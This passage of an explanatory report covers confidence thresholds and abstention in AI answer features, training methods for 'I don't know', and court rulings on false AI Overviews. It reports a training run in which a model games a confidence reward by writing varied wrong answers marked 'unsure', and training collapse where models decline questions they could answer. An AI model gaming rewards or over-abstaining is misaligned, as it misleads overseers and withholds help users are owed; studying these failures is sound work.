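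The system shouldn't discard a whole draft for one unsupported claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found at least one unsupported claim in 58.1% of overviews, so discarding every such draft would remove most of them. The system can instead delete the claim and keep the rest, unless the claim is a warning. It also needs to check more than support, which had almost no relation to accuracy in Agnoli and colleagues' health audit. The last row of the table therefore needs its own estimate, which could combine P(True), the sufficiency check and a second model's verdict, recalibrated on marked searches.

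The benefit of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong and each check catches 60 of them. If the checks are independent, about 16 errors remain. If the second check misses everything the first missed, all 40 remain. Asking the same model to review the same pages twice is closer to the second case.

### When the sources agree on a mistake

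The hardest error to catch is a false claim that all the retrieved pages repeat, such as the invented career of the supposed football player. The token probabilities are likely to be high because the model is restating the pages, and repeated samples agree because they draw on the same pages. The pages also pass the check from Joren and colleagues, who deliberately count text as sufficient if it contains a plausible answer, even a false one, because a working system has no answer key. Each statement has a supporting source, and a second model given the same pages will probably accept it too.

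The system could run the same question through a model without the pages and treat a disagreement as a warning. Similarly, Liu and colleagues recommend falling back on what the model learned in training when passages contradict one another. Checking for disagreement could keep advice to eat rocks out of an overview. It can't help with questions about a private individual or yesterday's news, where the model has no information beyond what is in the pages. It would also raise false alarms whenever the pages are right and the model's training is out of date.

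Calibration data can contain the same mistake as the system's answer. The people who mark answers as right or wrong often have to look them up, and if they find the pages that misled the system, they will mark the false answer as correct. The estimated error rate will then be too low, and a guarantee based on those marks will count the error as a correct answer.

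## Can a model be told or trained to keep to a threshold?

An estimate of p only helps if something compares it with the threshold. A developer can state the threshold in the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and leave the model to apply it. Training can instead build a threshold into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The third option is a confidence gate, which compares the estimate with the threshold outside the model.

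### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess because developers grade them with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers who train and choose models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

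DeepSeek-V3, told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the pages don't settle a question, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting doubt.

They propose changing the scoring and stating the rule in the prompt. Moon reports that a 2026 version of the paper scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p for answering and t for abstaining, so the model should answer when p is above t.

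The 2025 version gives no points for abstaining and deducts points for errors. The two rules are equivalent because subtracting the same amount from every possible score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | t |
| Subtract t | 1 − t | −t | 0 |
| Divide by 1 − t | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |

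Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore mean penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for an error. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the earlier example of a search page with good results, an error did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, and the threshold was 0.90. The penalty on this scale is 9 because a right answer adds so little to what the links already offer.

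Kalai and colleagues hope that a single model could be the best choice at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. That would suit a company that wants one model for both chat and search. According to Moon, when the same researchers tried the rule on four leading models, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a system that always abstains. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a threshold of 0.75, and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

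### Naming the option matters more than the number

A model might abstain more because it is applying the threshold, or only because the prompt mentions that it can abstain. Moon designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. He tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. Each of the 12 versions answered 500 short factual questions, half from the quiz set TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

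The prompts stated the rule of Kalai and colleagues at different values of t. Some added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions, without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 versions, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
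| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the extra line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the extra line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

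Models that already abstain on 93% of questions have little room to abstain more. But the three larger models in the table had plenty of room, and their rates rose by only one to three points. Across the eight additional models that Moon tested, the change ranged from −0.6 to +4.8 points.

The decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. A model that applies a threshold can't decline a question at a lower threshold, such as 0.5, and then answer it at a higher one, such as 0.9. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of questions got decisions that were inconsistent in this way, and for one version the figure was 40%. Wording had a larger effect than the threshold. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the threshold rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that only permitted the reply "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

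The models might have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer. Supplying the probability wasn't enough to make the models follow the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following it exactly and 0 means ignoring it. The average rose to 0.182 when he removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Some models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated one, which may explain part of the failure.

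Moon then replaced the models' own decisions about when to answer with a gate. Each model answered every question, and the gate showed an answer only if its recalibrated P(True), the model's estimate that the answer is true, was above the threshold. Raising the threshold can never make such a gate show more answers. With the calibration fitted to the test questions themselves, the gate showed 46% of answers at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and those answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7–9% of questions at every threshold. The gate had a clear advantage at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was smaller and uncertain.

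After calibration on TriviaQA, the gate let through 29% of answers on the more obscure PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, and scored worse than always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. A gate reliably controls how often a system answers, but the answers it lets through can still fall short of the threshold.

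### Larger models follow a stated threshold loosely

Moon's models are smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave four larger models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They prompted each model to rate its confidence silently, answer if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking a better-informed system. They varied the threshold T from 0 to 100.

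GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did abstain more as T rose. Its decisions depended about equally on T and on its confidence in the answer, which the researchers had measured beforehand. But it didn't apply the threshold as instructed. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the value of T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence this gives a T of 46, although a model following the instruction would keep answering until T reached 80. At 100% confidence it gives 82, so GPT-4o would usually still abstain with T at 90. Moon points out that GPT-4o also declined 47% of the questions when T was only 10. It should have answered them all, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

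The other models had different biases. A model that treats its confidence and the threshold as being on the same scale would have a multiplier of 1. DeepSeek's multiplier was 1.05, but Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had one of 0.66. With the original prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until T reached 80, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain on everything when T was 100.

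Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence by adding a pattern to its internal activations. Gemma abstained 7% of the time when they strengthened the high-confidence pattern and 66.5% of the time when they strengthened the low-confidence one. Abstention in these models therefore depends on internal confidence. The models seem to have trouble comparing that confidence with a number in the prompt.

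Telling models the rewards and penalties has not worked much better. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a confidence score, lists principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and states the payoffs. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.4 only if p is above 0.7.

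On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with this prompt and got 64.5% of those right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 71% and got 67.8% right, and Llama 3 8B answered 45% and got 48.5% right. The prompt made answers more reliable than a plain question did, but all three models got fewer than 70% of their answers right. Under the prompt's payoffs, they would have scored higher by always abstaining, as would the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

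Zong and colleagues then tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, in a version without the principles. A penalty of 100 for an error raises the threshold above 0.99, but the error rate among the answers hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. A reward of 40 for abstaining reduced the error rate to 28.5%, but the model should never have answered at all under that payoff, because a right answer earned only 1 point.

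They also compared this prompt with a simple instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. With that instruction, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. A developer therefore can't predict the instruction's effect on one model from its effect on another.

By contrast, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 leading models of 2025 typically abstained less than 1% of the time on questions about school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, even with a stated penalty of 100 for an error. The newer models in the test by Kalai and colleagues were more responsive, so this may be improving, but they still weren't selective enough to do better than staying silent at the thresholds a search page would need.

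### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to ask it many questions, grade its answers and train it further on examples made from the results. Each example keeps the model's answer if it was right, and otherwise expresses doubt or gives "I don't know" as the response. The threshold is whatever rule the developer used to sort the questions.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) compared one such method, R-Tuning, with their own. They trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and tested on Pararel and other sets, including Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table gives the share of all questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. This share falls when the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

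| | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| An and Xu's method | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% |

R-Tuning worked well on questions like the Pararel ones used in training. On TriviaQA, however, the model withheld most of the answers it used to get right. It seems to have learned which Pararel questions to decline, and then declined far too many unfamiliar ones.

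An and Xu use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure", and a second program groups the answers by meaning. The total reward for an answer is

reward = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × format

The confidence part is 1 if the model labels an answer "sure" when at least five of the ten samples share it, or "unsure" when fewer do. Otherwise it is 0. The accuracy part is 1 for a correct answer, and the format part is for following the required layout. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention.

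When An and Xu set the accuracy weight to zero, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the confidence reward by writing varied wrong answers and marking them "unsure". The accuracy reward fixed that, but the model still earns the confidence reward for being "sure" when all ten samples make the same mistake, and more training won't change this. The reward trains the model to base its confidence on agreement among samples, which can't reveal repeated errors. The cut-off of five samples out of ten is also fixed during training, so it can't be raised afterwards to require more certainty.

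### Training with a penalty for errors

A more direct approach uses the exam rule itself as the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, which makes it worth answering when the probability of being right is above

λ/(1 + λ)

Researchers trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty (λ), first on logic puzzles. The copy trained with no penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. The copies trained with λ at 1, 2 or 5 got less than 2% wrong. They declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

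The trade-off was less sharp on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model was somewhat larger. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised accuracy on the answered ones from 88.6% to 95.8%, with the model declining 34% of the problems. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the model trained without a penalty loses about 0.25 points per problem, and the one trained with λ at 10 gains about 0.35. The same pattern appeared on medical questions, including a set the model had not trained on.

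A company would rather train one model that adjusts to whatever threshold the prompt states than train separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying the penalty λ in the prompt and the reward together. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, looked more closely at this kind of training, using Qwen3-14B and factual questions. Their reward depends on the threshold τ in the prompt:

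- 1 − τ for a right answer
- −τ for a wrong answer
- 0 for abstaining

With τ at 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Some copies of the model were trained with rewards that matched the thresholds in their prompts, which were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Other copies saw the same thresholds but always got the reward for 0.75. In tests, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 points with matched rewards and 2.2 points with the fixed reward, so matching gave no visible extra control. The average score was higher with matched rewards, but results varied so much between training runs that this could be chance.

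One reason is that training compares the reward for each of the eight responses to a question with the average reward for the others. Suppose that all eight are answers and two are right. With τ at 0.60, the right ones earn 0.40 and the wrong ones −0.60. With τ at 0.90, they earn 0.10 and −0.90. The gap is 1 both times, so both thresholds have the same effect on training. The size of the penalty for an error matters only in groups where at least one response abstains.

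Moon instead tried teaching the decision by example, training one of his models, OLMo 3 7B, on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A single training run with four thresholds gave a more sensible pattern, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both models go back to answering more than 90% of questions at 0.75. A product's prompt contains many such instructions, and any of them could have the same effect.

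### How training can end in silence

With λ at 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when a model could answer many of the questions correctly.

Suppose λ is 3 and a model would get half its questions right 95% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.80 per question in the first half and loses 1.40 per question in the second. The best policy is to answer only the first half, which averages 0.40 across all questions. A model that starts by answering everything averages −0.30, and it can raise that score by answering fewer questions of both kinds. If it does so before it has learned to tell the two halves apart, it may also stop answering the questions it usually gets right.

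Developers usually include a safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which answered freely. Che and colleagues prove that this safeguard fails when it is most needed. If a is the probability that the model answers, each training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to

a(1 − a) × (expected score from answering + pull back towards the original model)

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model answers less often, the reward for useful answers and the pull back towards the original model both shrink towards zero. But the average reward rises from −0.30 towards 0, so a developer watching the training curve sees steady improvement.

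A common variant of the training also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. When only one response in a group of eight is an answer and the rest abstain, that answer gets a score of about +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whatever the penalty was. The training then has the same effect as if the penalty were 1, so the threshold becomes 0.5.

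The collapse can happen only if answering everything loses points on average, the model's decisions on different questions share some weights, and the model can choose to abstain. In a test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Recovery is possible but can be slow. Mohamadi and colleagues' model with λ at 10 declined to answer 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

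Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, c. It earns one reward for being right and another for an honest report:

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when c is 0.8. A model that reports 0 still feels a strong push upwards, so it has no silent state to get stuck in. The system compares c with the threshold only after training, which means that the repair moves the threshold out of the weights and into a gate.

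Training a model to report its confidence has its own risks. Moon used a different method, teaching OLMo 3 to copy a recalibrated score, and in two of three runs the model reported 29% for almost every answer. A threshold can't separate good answers from bad ones when they have the same score. The method worked better on a second model.

### Prompt, weights or gate

Terven and colleagues tested all three places for the threshold on the same model. One gate used recalibrated P(True). The other used a separate selector, which they trained to predict whether an answer was right, using four marked answers from the model to each of 2,000 questions. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The scores use their reward, so always abstaining scores 0.

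| Where the threshold is | Coverage, TriviaQA | Error rate among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no extra training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Prompt and weights, reward matched to the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Gate using P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Gate using the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

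The selector answered more quiz questions than the P(True) gate and made fewer errors. At a threshold of 0.85, it showed 20.9% of the answers, and 88.7% of those were right, whereas the P(True) gate showed only two answers out of 2,000. Training the selector took a little over half an hour per run, compared with about two hours for the model itself.

None of the methods did better than always abstaining on Natural Questions, the set closest to real searches. The selector and both calibrations came from TriviaQA, so this is the same difficulty Moon found when he moved his gate to new questions. The marking was also too strict, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 of the responses and found that 40 marked as errors were right. With those corrections, the selector was about level with always abstaining.

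Calibrating a gate may not take much data. In one of Moon's tests, a gate at 0.75 did worse than silence when calibrated on 100 marked answers, but better than silence with 200. Using 2,540 improved the result only slightly more. All the marked answers came from TriviaQA, while the test questions were split evenly between TriviaQA and PopQA. Subjects such as medicine would still need their own marked answers.

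Mohamadi and colleagues provide good evidence on the other side. On MATH, they compared their fixed-penalty models with a simple gate, a model that reported its confidence and answered only when it was above a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the fixed-penalty models did better once errors were penalized. Their advantage was greatest at high penalties, which correspond to the strict thresholds a search page needs.

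A possible explanation is that a high threshold depends on small differences between very confident answers, such as 92% and 97%, and reported confidence is often too crude to show them. A model trained for one penalty can learn to make that distinction without expressing it as a number. The gate relied on the model's own reported confidence, so a trained selector like the one Terven and colleagues used might have narrowed the gap. The result is still evidence against assuming that a gate is always better, especially for a product with a single, stable threshold.

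### One model for chat and search

In the earlier examples, a chatbot with no fallback needed a threshold of 0.75 and a search page with good results needed 0.90. If a company put these numbers in the two products' prompts and the search version abstained more often, the instruction might be working, or other wording in the prompts might explain the difference. To find out, the company would have to swap the two numbers, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the behaviour changed with them.

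If a company trains the threshold into the weights, it would have to run separate models for its chatbot and its search page or accept a worse result in one of them. On Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH problems, the model trained with λ at 1 got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, and the one trained with λ at 10 got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong. With the chatbot's penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the λ = 1 model scores 0.69 per problem and the λ = 10 model scores 0.55. With the search page's penalty of 9, the scores are 0.31 and 0.38.

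A gate lets one model serve both the chatbot and the search page. If an answer has an 84% chance of being right, the chatbot can give it and the search page can show only the links. The company can also change either threshold in an afternoon, without retraining the model. But the gate needs an answer to score, so the model has to write its best one even when it is unsure, and the company pays for search drafts that nobody sees. At the selector's coverage of 30.9%, the model would write about three drafts for every one shown. Each product also needs its own calibration, because people ask a chatbot different questions than they type into a search box.

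The company could also combine the approaches. Mohamadi and colleagues tried passing each question through a series of models, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. On the logic puzzles, this reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts. If the first model abstained, a search page could stop there and show the links, while the chatbot could pass the question on because its user has nothing else to read.

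Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one short answer, but an AI Overview makes about 13 separate claims. A model that has learned only to answer or abstain would have to withhold the whole overview to avoid one bad claim. A gate can remove just that claim, but only if the company has labeled examples of individual claims to calibrate it on.

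## Who is liable when an unsolicited answer is false?

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled that a false AI Overview was Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the protection German law gives ordinary search results. In September a court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to AI Mode. These rulings make mistakes about named people and companies more expensive for Google, but they hardly change the cost of bad general advice, such as an incomplete answer about liver tests, because such advice is hard to sue over.

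### The Munich publishers

The case concerned a Munich publishing house, which sells books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond. On January 20, 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and steps for victims to take. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete offered the word "scam", so a reader could come across the accusation without having thought to search for it.

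The overview had confused the publishers with other companies. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers. Checking each statement against its source could therefore have caught this error, but not the football player's false identity, which several pages supported.

The publishers emailed a complaint on February 2. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Eight days later a similar overview appeared, and on February 24 Google asked them for more information.

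### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for a harmful statement. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is indirectly responsible, and becomes liable once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, justified this rule on the grounds that search engines can't check every page they list and that people couldn't make sense of the web without them.

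The Munich judges found that neither ground applied to overviews. Google could check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting their owners. Readers could also navigate the web with the links alone, so they did not need the overview. The second point resembles the argument that a good fallback justifies a higher threshold, but the court used it to decide who was responsible, not how accurate an answer must be.

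The overview had also answered the question in its own words and made claims that were not on any of the linked pages. The court attributed those claims to Google because the company had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. Otherwise the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never accused them of anything.

Google's lawyers argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to check every link.

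The court didn't discuss Google's notice that AI responses may include mistakes. It found that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. A prominent notice would have weakened that finding but probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the rule about headlines applies whether or not readers know that newspapers make mistakes.

Freedom of expression didn't protect the overview either. The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But the court gave this opinion less weight because it rested on a false connection and because an algorithm had produced it, so it didn't express anyone's conviction.

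### The remedy and the appeal

The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order that forbids Google to repeat the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order isn't limited to Germany, and Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers didn't request damages in these proceedings and received none.

By the time of the ruling, the same search produced a different overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this removed the need for an order. The judges disagreed because Google couldn't rule out that its system would generate the old claims again.

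Google said in June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow" (So (2026), *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, citing Reuters). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force. German law doesn't allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim proceedings, so that court may first consider AI answers in a different case. Vetrugno points to a May 2026 unfair-competition ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, which allowed an appeal.

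The Munich ruling leaves open whether Google is liable for a false overview before anyone complains. The judges raised the possibility of requiring a complaint first, but didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice.

The Aachen case doesn't settle this either. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode told people that a doctor had been suspended and convicted of a crime. Both claims were actually about another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on August 28, the day he learned of the answer, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter also failed, and on September 24 the court issued an interim injunction. The court said that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is plausible, because a specific objection gives the model something new to check. Just asking the model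 to review its answer might have repeated the confusion.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company objected that overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its brands when users asked for them. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim, finding that Google doesn't steer the content of the text. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich judges' view that Google controls the algorithms. But the Berlin case was about trade mark law, which in Europe covers a company's use of a brand in its own commercial communication, and a summary of other sellers' offers isn't necessarily such use. So the ruling doesn't show that Google would escape liability in Berlin for a false accusation.

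### Overviews and chatbots in other courts

In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for content that someone else provided. Whether it covers text written by a company's own model is much the same question as the one in Munich.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts because of a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October, but his case concerns false accusations in the output of Google's chatbots and its Gemma model. Neither court had ruled on Google's liability by the end of 2025.

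In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac complained in December 2025 that an AI overview had wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently by confusing him with another man. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled his concert after seeing the claim and later apologised.

| Lawsuit | What produced the text | Did the user choose an AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | AI Overview | No | Interim injunction against Google |
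| Wolf River Electric, Minnesota | AI Overview | No | No ruling on liability by the end of 2025 |
| Perfume company, Berlin | AI Overview and AI Mode | In AI Mode only | Trade mark claim rejected |
| Doctor, Aachen | AI Mode | Yes | Interim injunction against Google |
| Robby Starbuck, Delaware | Chatbots and Gemma | Yes | No ruling on liability by the end of 2025 |
| Mark Walters, Georgia | ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI won in May 2025 |

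The German courts gave little weight to whether the reader had asked for an AI answer. The Aachen judges applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, which users open themselves. Vetrugno reports that a Hamburg court had already applied the law on personal reputation to a fabricated chatbot statement. The Berlin judges described the difference between an overview that appears by default and a mode that users switch on, then treated the two alike. The Munich and Aachen courts focused on who made the statement and who could have checked it.

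The Georgia case suggests that liability could depend partly on whether the reader chose to consult an AI. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because it found no proof of fault or damage, and partly because ChatGPT had warned its users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. Google would find it harder to use the second defence against MacIsaac, because the concert's organisers acted on the overview, and people who search for a musician haven't agreed to consult an unreliable chatbot.

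### What liability does to the threshold

A threshold based only on readers' interests leaves out the person or business an answer is about. If an overview wrongly calls a shop a scam, a reader may lose little by buying elsewhere, but the shop could lose much of its business. Liability makes the provider take some of that harm into account.

In the earlier example, the provider's threshold was 47% and its readers' was 90%. To close that gap, the provider's legal costs per error would have to average 6.5 times what a right answer earns. If only one false statement in 1,000 led to a claim, the average claim would have to cost the provider 6,500 times what a right answer earns.

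An injunction may not make a provider more careful in advance. The provider pays legal fees and spends some staff time, but it faces large fines only if the false claim reappears. If courts also decide that liability begins with a complaint, the cheapest response is to answer complaints quickly and block the statements people complain about. Google could do that without raising its threshold for showing answers about people who haven't complained. Damages for the first false statement, which Wolf River is seeking, would give Google more reason to be careful beforehand.

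None of this helps much when the false answer is general advice. A patient who skipped an appointment after reading an overview would have to prove what it said, that they relied on it, and that it made them sicker. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots of false answers, but a patient who trusts the answer has no reason to save it.

European product liability law did not cover wrong advice in a similar case about a newspaper. An Austrian paper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts might treat software differently, but a provider that considers only its legal risk will still worry more about false statements that damage a shop's reputation than about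 wrong doses.

### Could liability suppress true answers?

The Munich ruling partly supports the fear that it could. Google showed the court customer reviews and forum posts in which people complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. The judges replied that anonymous reviews didn't prove the claims, and that Google had to prove them because they were damaging. Review sites can keep publishing such complaints until someone alerts them to a violation. Google therefore faces a stricter rule for summarising customers' complaints than a review site does for publishing them.

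This could make a provider withhold a useful warning. Suppose an answer about a fraudulent company is 95% likely to be right. Readers with a threshold of 90% would benefit from seeing it. But a provider that fears a lawsuit as much as the earlier provider feared bad publicity has a threshold of 96%, so it shows only the links.

Rich or powerful people can also threaten to sue over true statements. In the same example, the provider earned 1 from a right answer and 0.2 from a reader who used the links. If a true answer brings an average legal cost of more than 0.8, the provider does better by staying silent, even when it is certain the answer is true. More evidence won't change that decision, because the cost doesn't depend on the answer being wrong. A rule that made it easy for courts to dismiss weak lawsuits early would protect true answers better than a lower accuracy standard.

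Small companies may also disappear from AI answers. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects search engines to stop naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. Such caution makes sense, since mistaken identity caused the errors in Munich and Aachen. It would protect a shop whose name resembles another's from false accusations, but the shop would also lose recommendations.

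Providers can avoid liability without staying silent. The later Munich overview distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, which helped both the publisher and anyone who had heard a rumour. Google could also write that some reviewers report undelivered subscriptions, with links, instead of stating that the shop doesn't deliver. The court objected to claims Google had formulated itself, so accurate attribution would probably carry less risk, though the judges didn't consider wording like this.

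Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could remove AI overviews from Germany and still have a search engine, but that some chatbot companies might leave a country that held them liable for false claims, because the AI's answers are their whole service.

### Regulators' measures

Regulators could deal with bad advice that no individual can sue over, but the main British and European measures of 2025 and early 2026 concerned publishers' control of their pages. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to set rules for AI Overviews. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI answers without leaving the ordinary results. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 that also covers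 this choice for publishers. Neither the proposal nor the investigation gives readers a way to turn overviews off.

In March 2024 the Commission asked Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, under the Digital Services Act, how they were limiting the risks of generative AI, including false answers. The Act obliges very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to the public. It could support a demand for error rates on health searches, but the request set no standard for accuracy. The EU's AI Act didn't help the Munich publishers either. The judges noted that the AI Act lets people complain to a regulator in addition to using their existing rights, so the publishers had to rely on older German law.

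## How should a default-on feature's silence be tested?

To set a standard for AI Overviews, a regulator would need a way to test them. Accuracy, the obvious measure, covers only the answers a feature shows. It leaves out how many searches the feature answered, how much harm its errors did, and what people still had when it stayed silent.

### A 95% accurate feature can be worse than nothing

Suppose testers run the same 1,000 searches through two features. Feature A answers 600 and gets 30 wrong. Feature B answers 300 and gets 6 wrong. On the searches they answer, A is 95% accurate and B is 98% accurate, so B looks better by this measure.

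A fuller score uses the values from the earlier threshold examples. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and a search left to the links is worth 0.6:

score = right answers − L × wrong answers + 0.6 × unanswered searches

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score if L = 3 | Score if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 570 | 30 | 400 | 570 − 90 + 240 = 720 | 570 − 270 + 240 = 540 |
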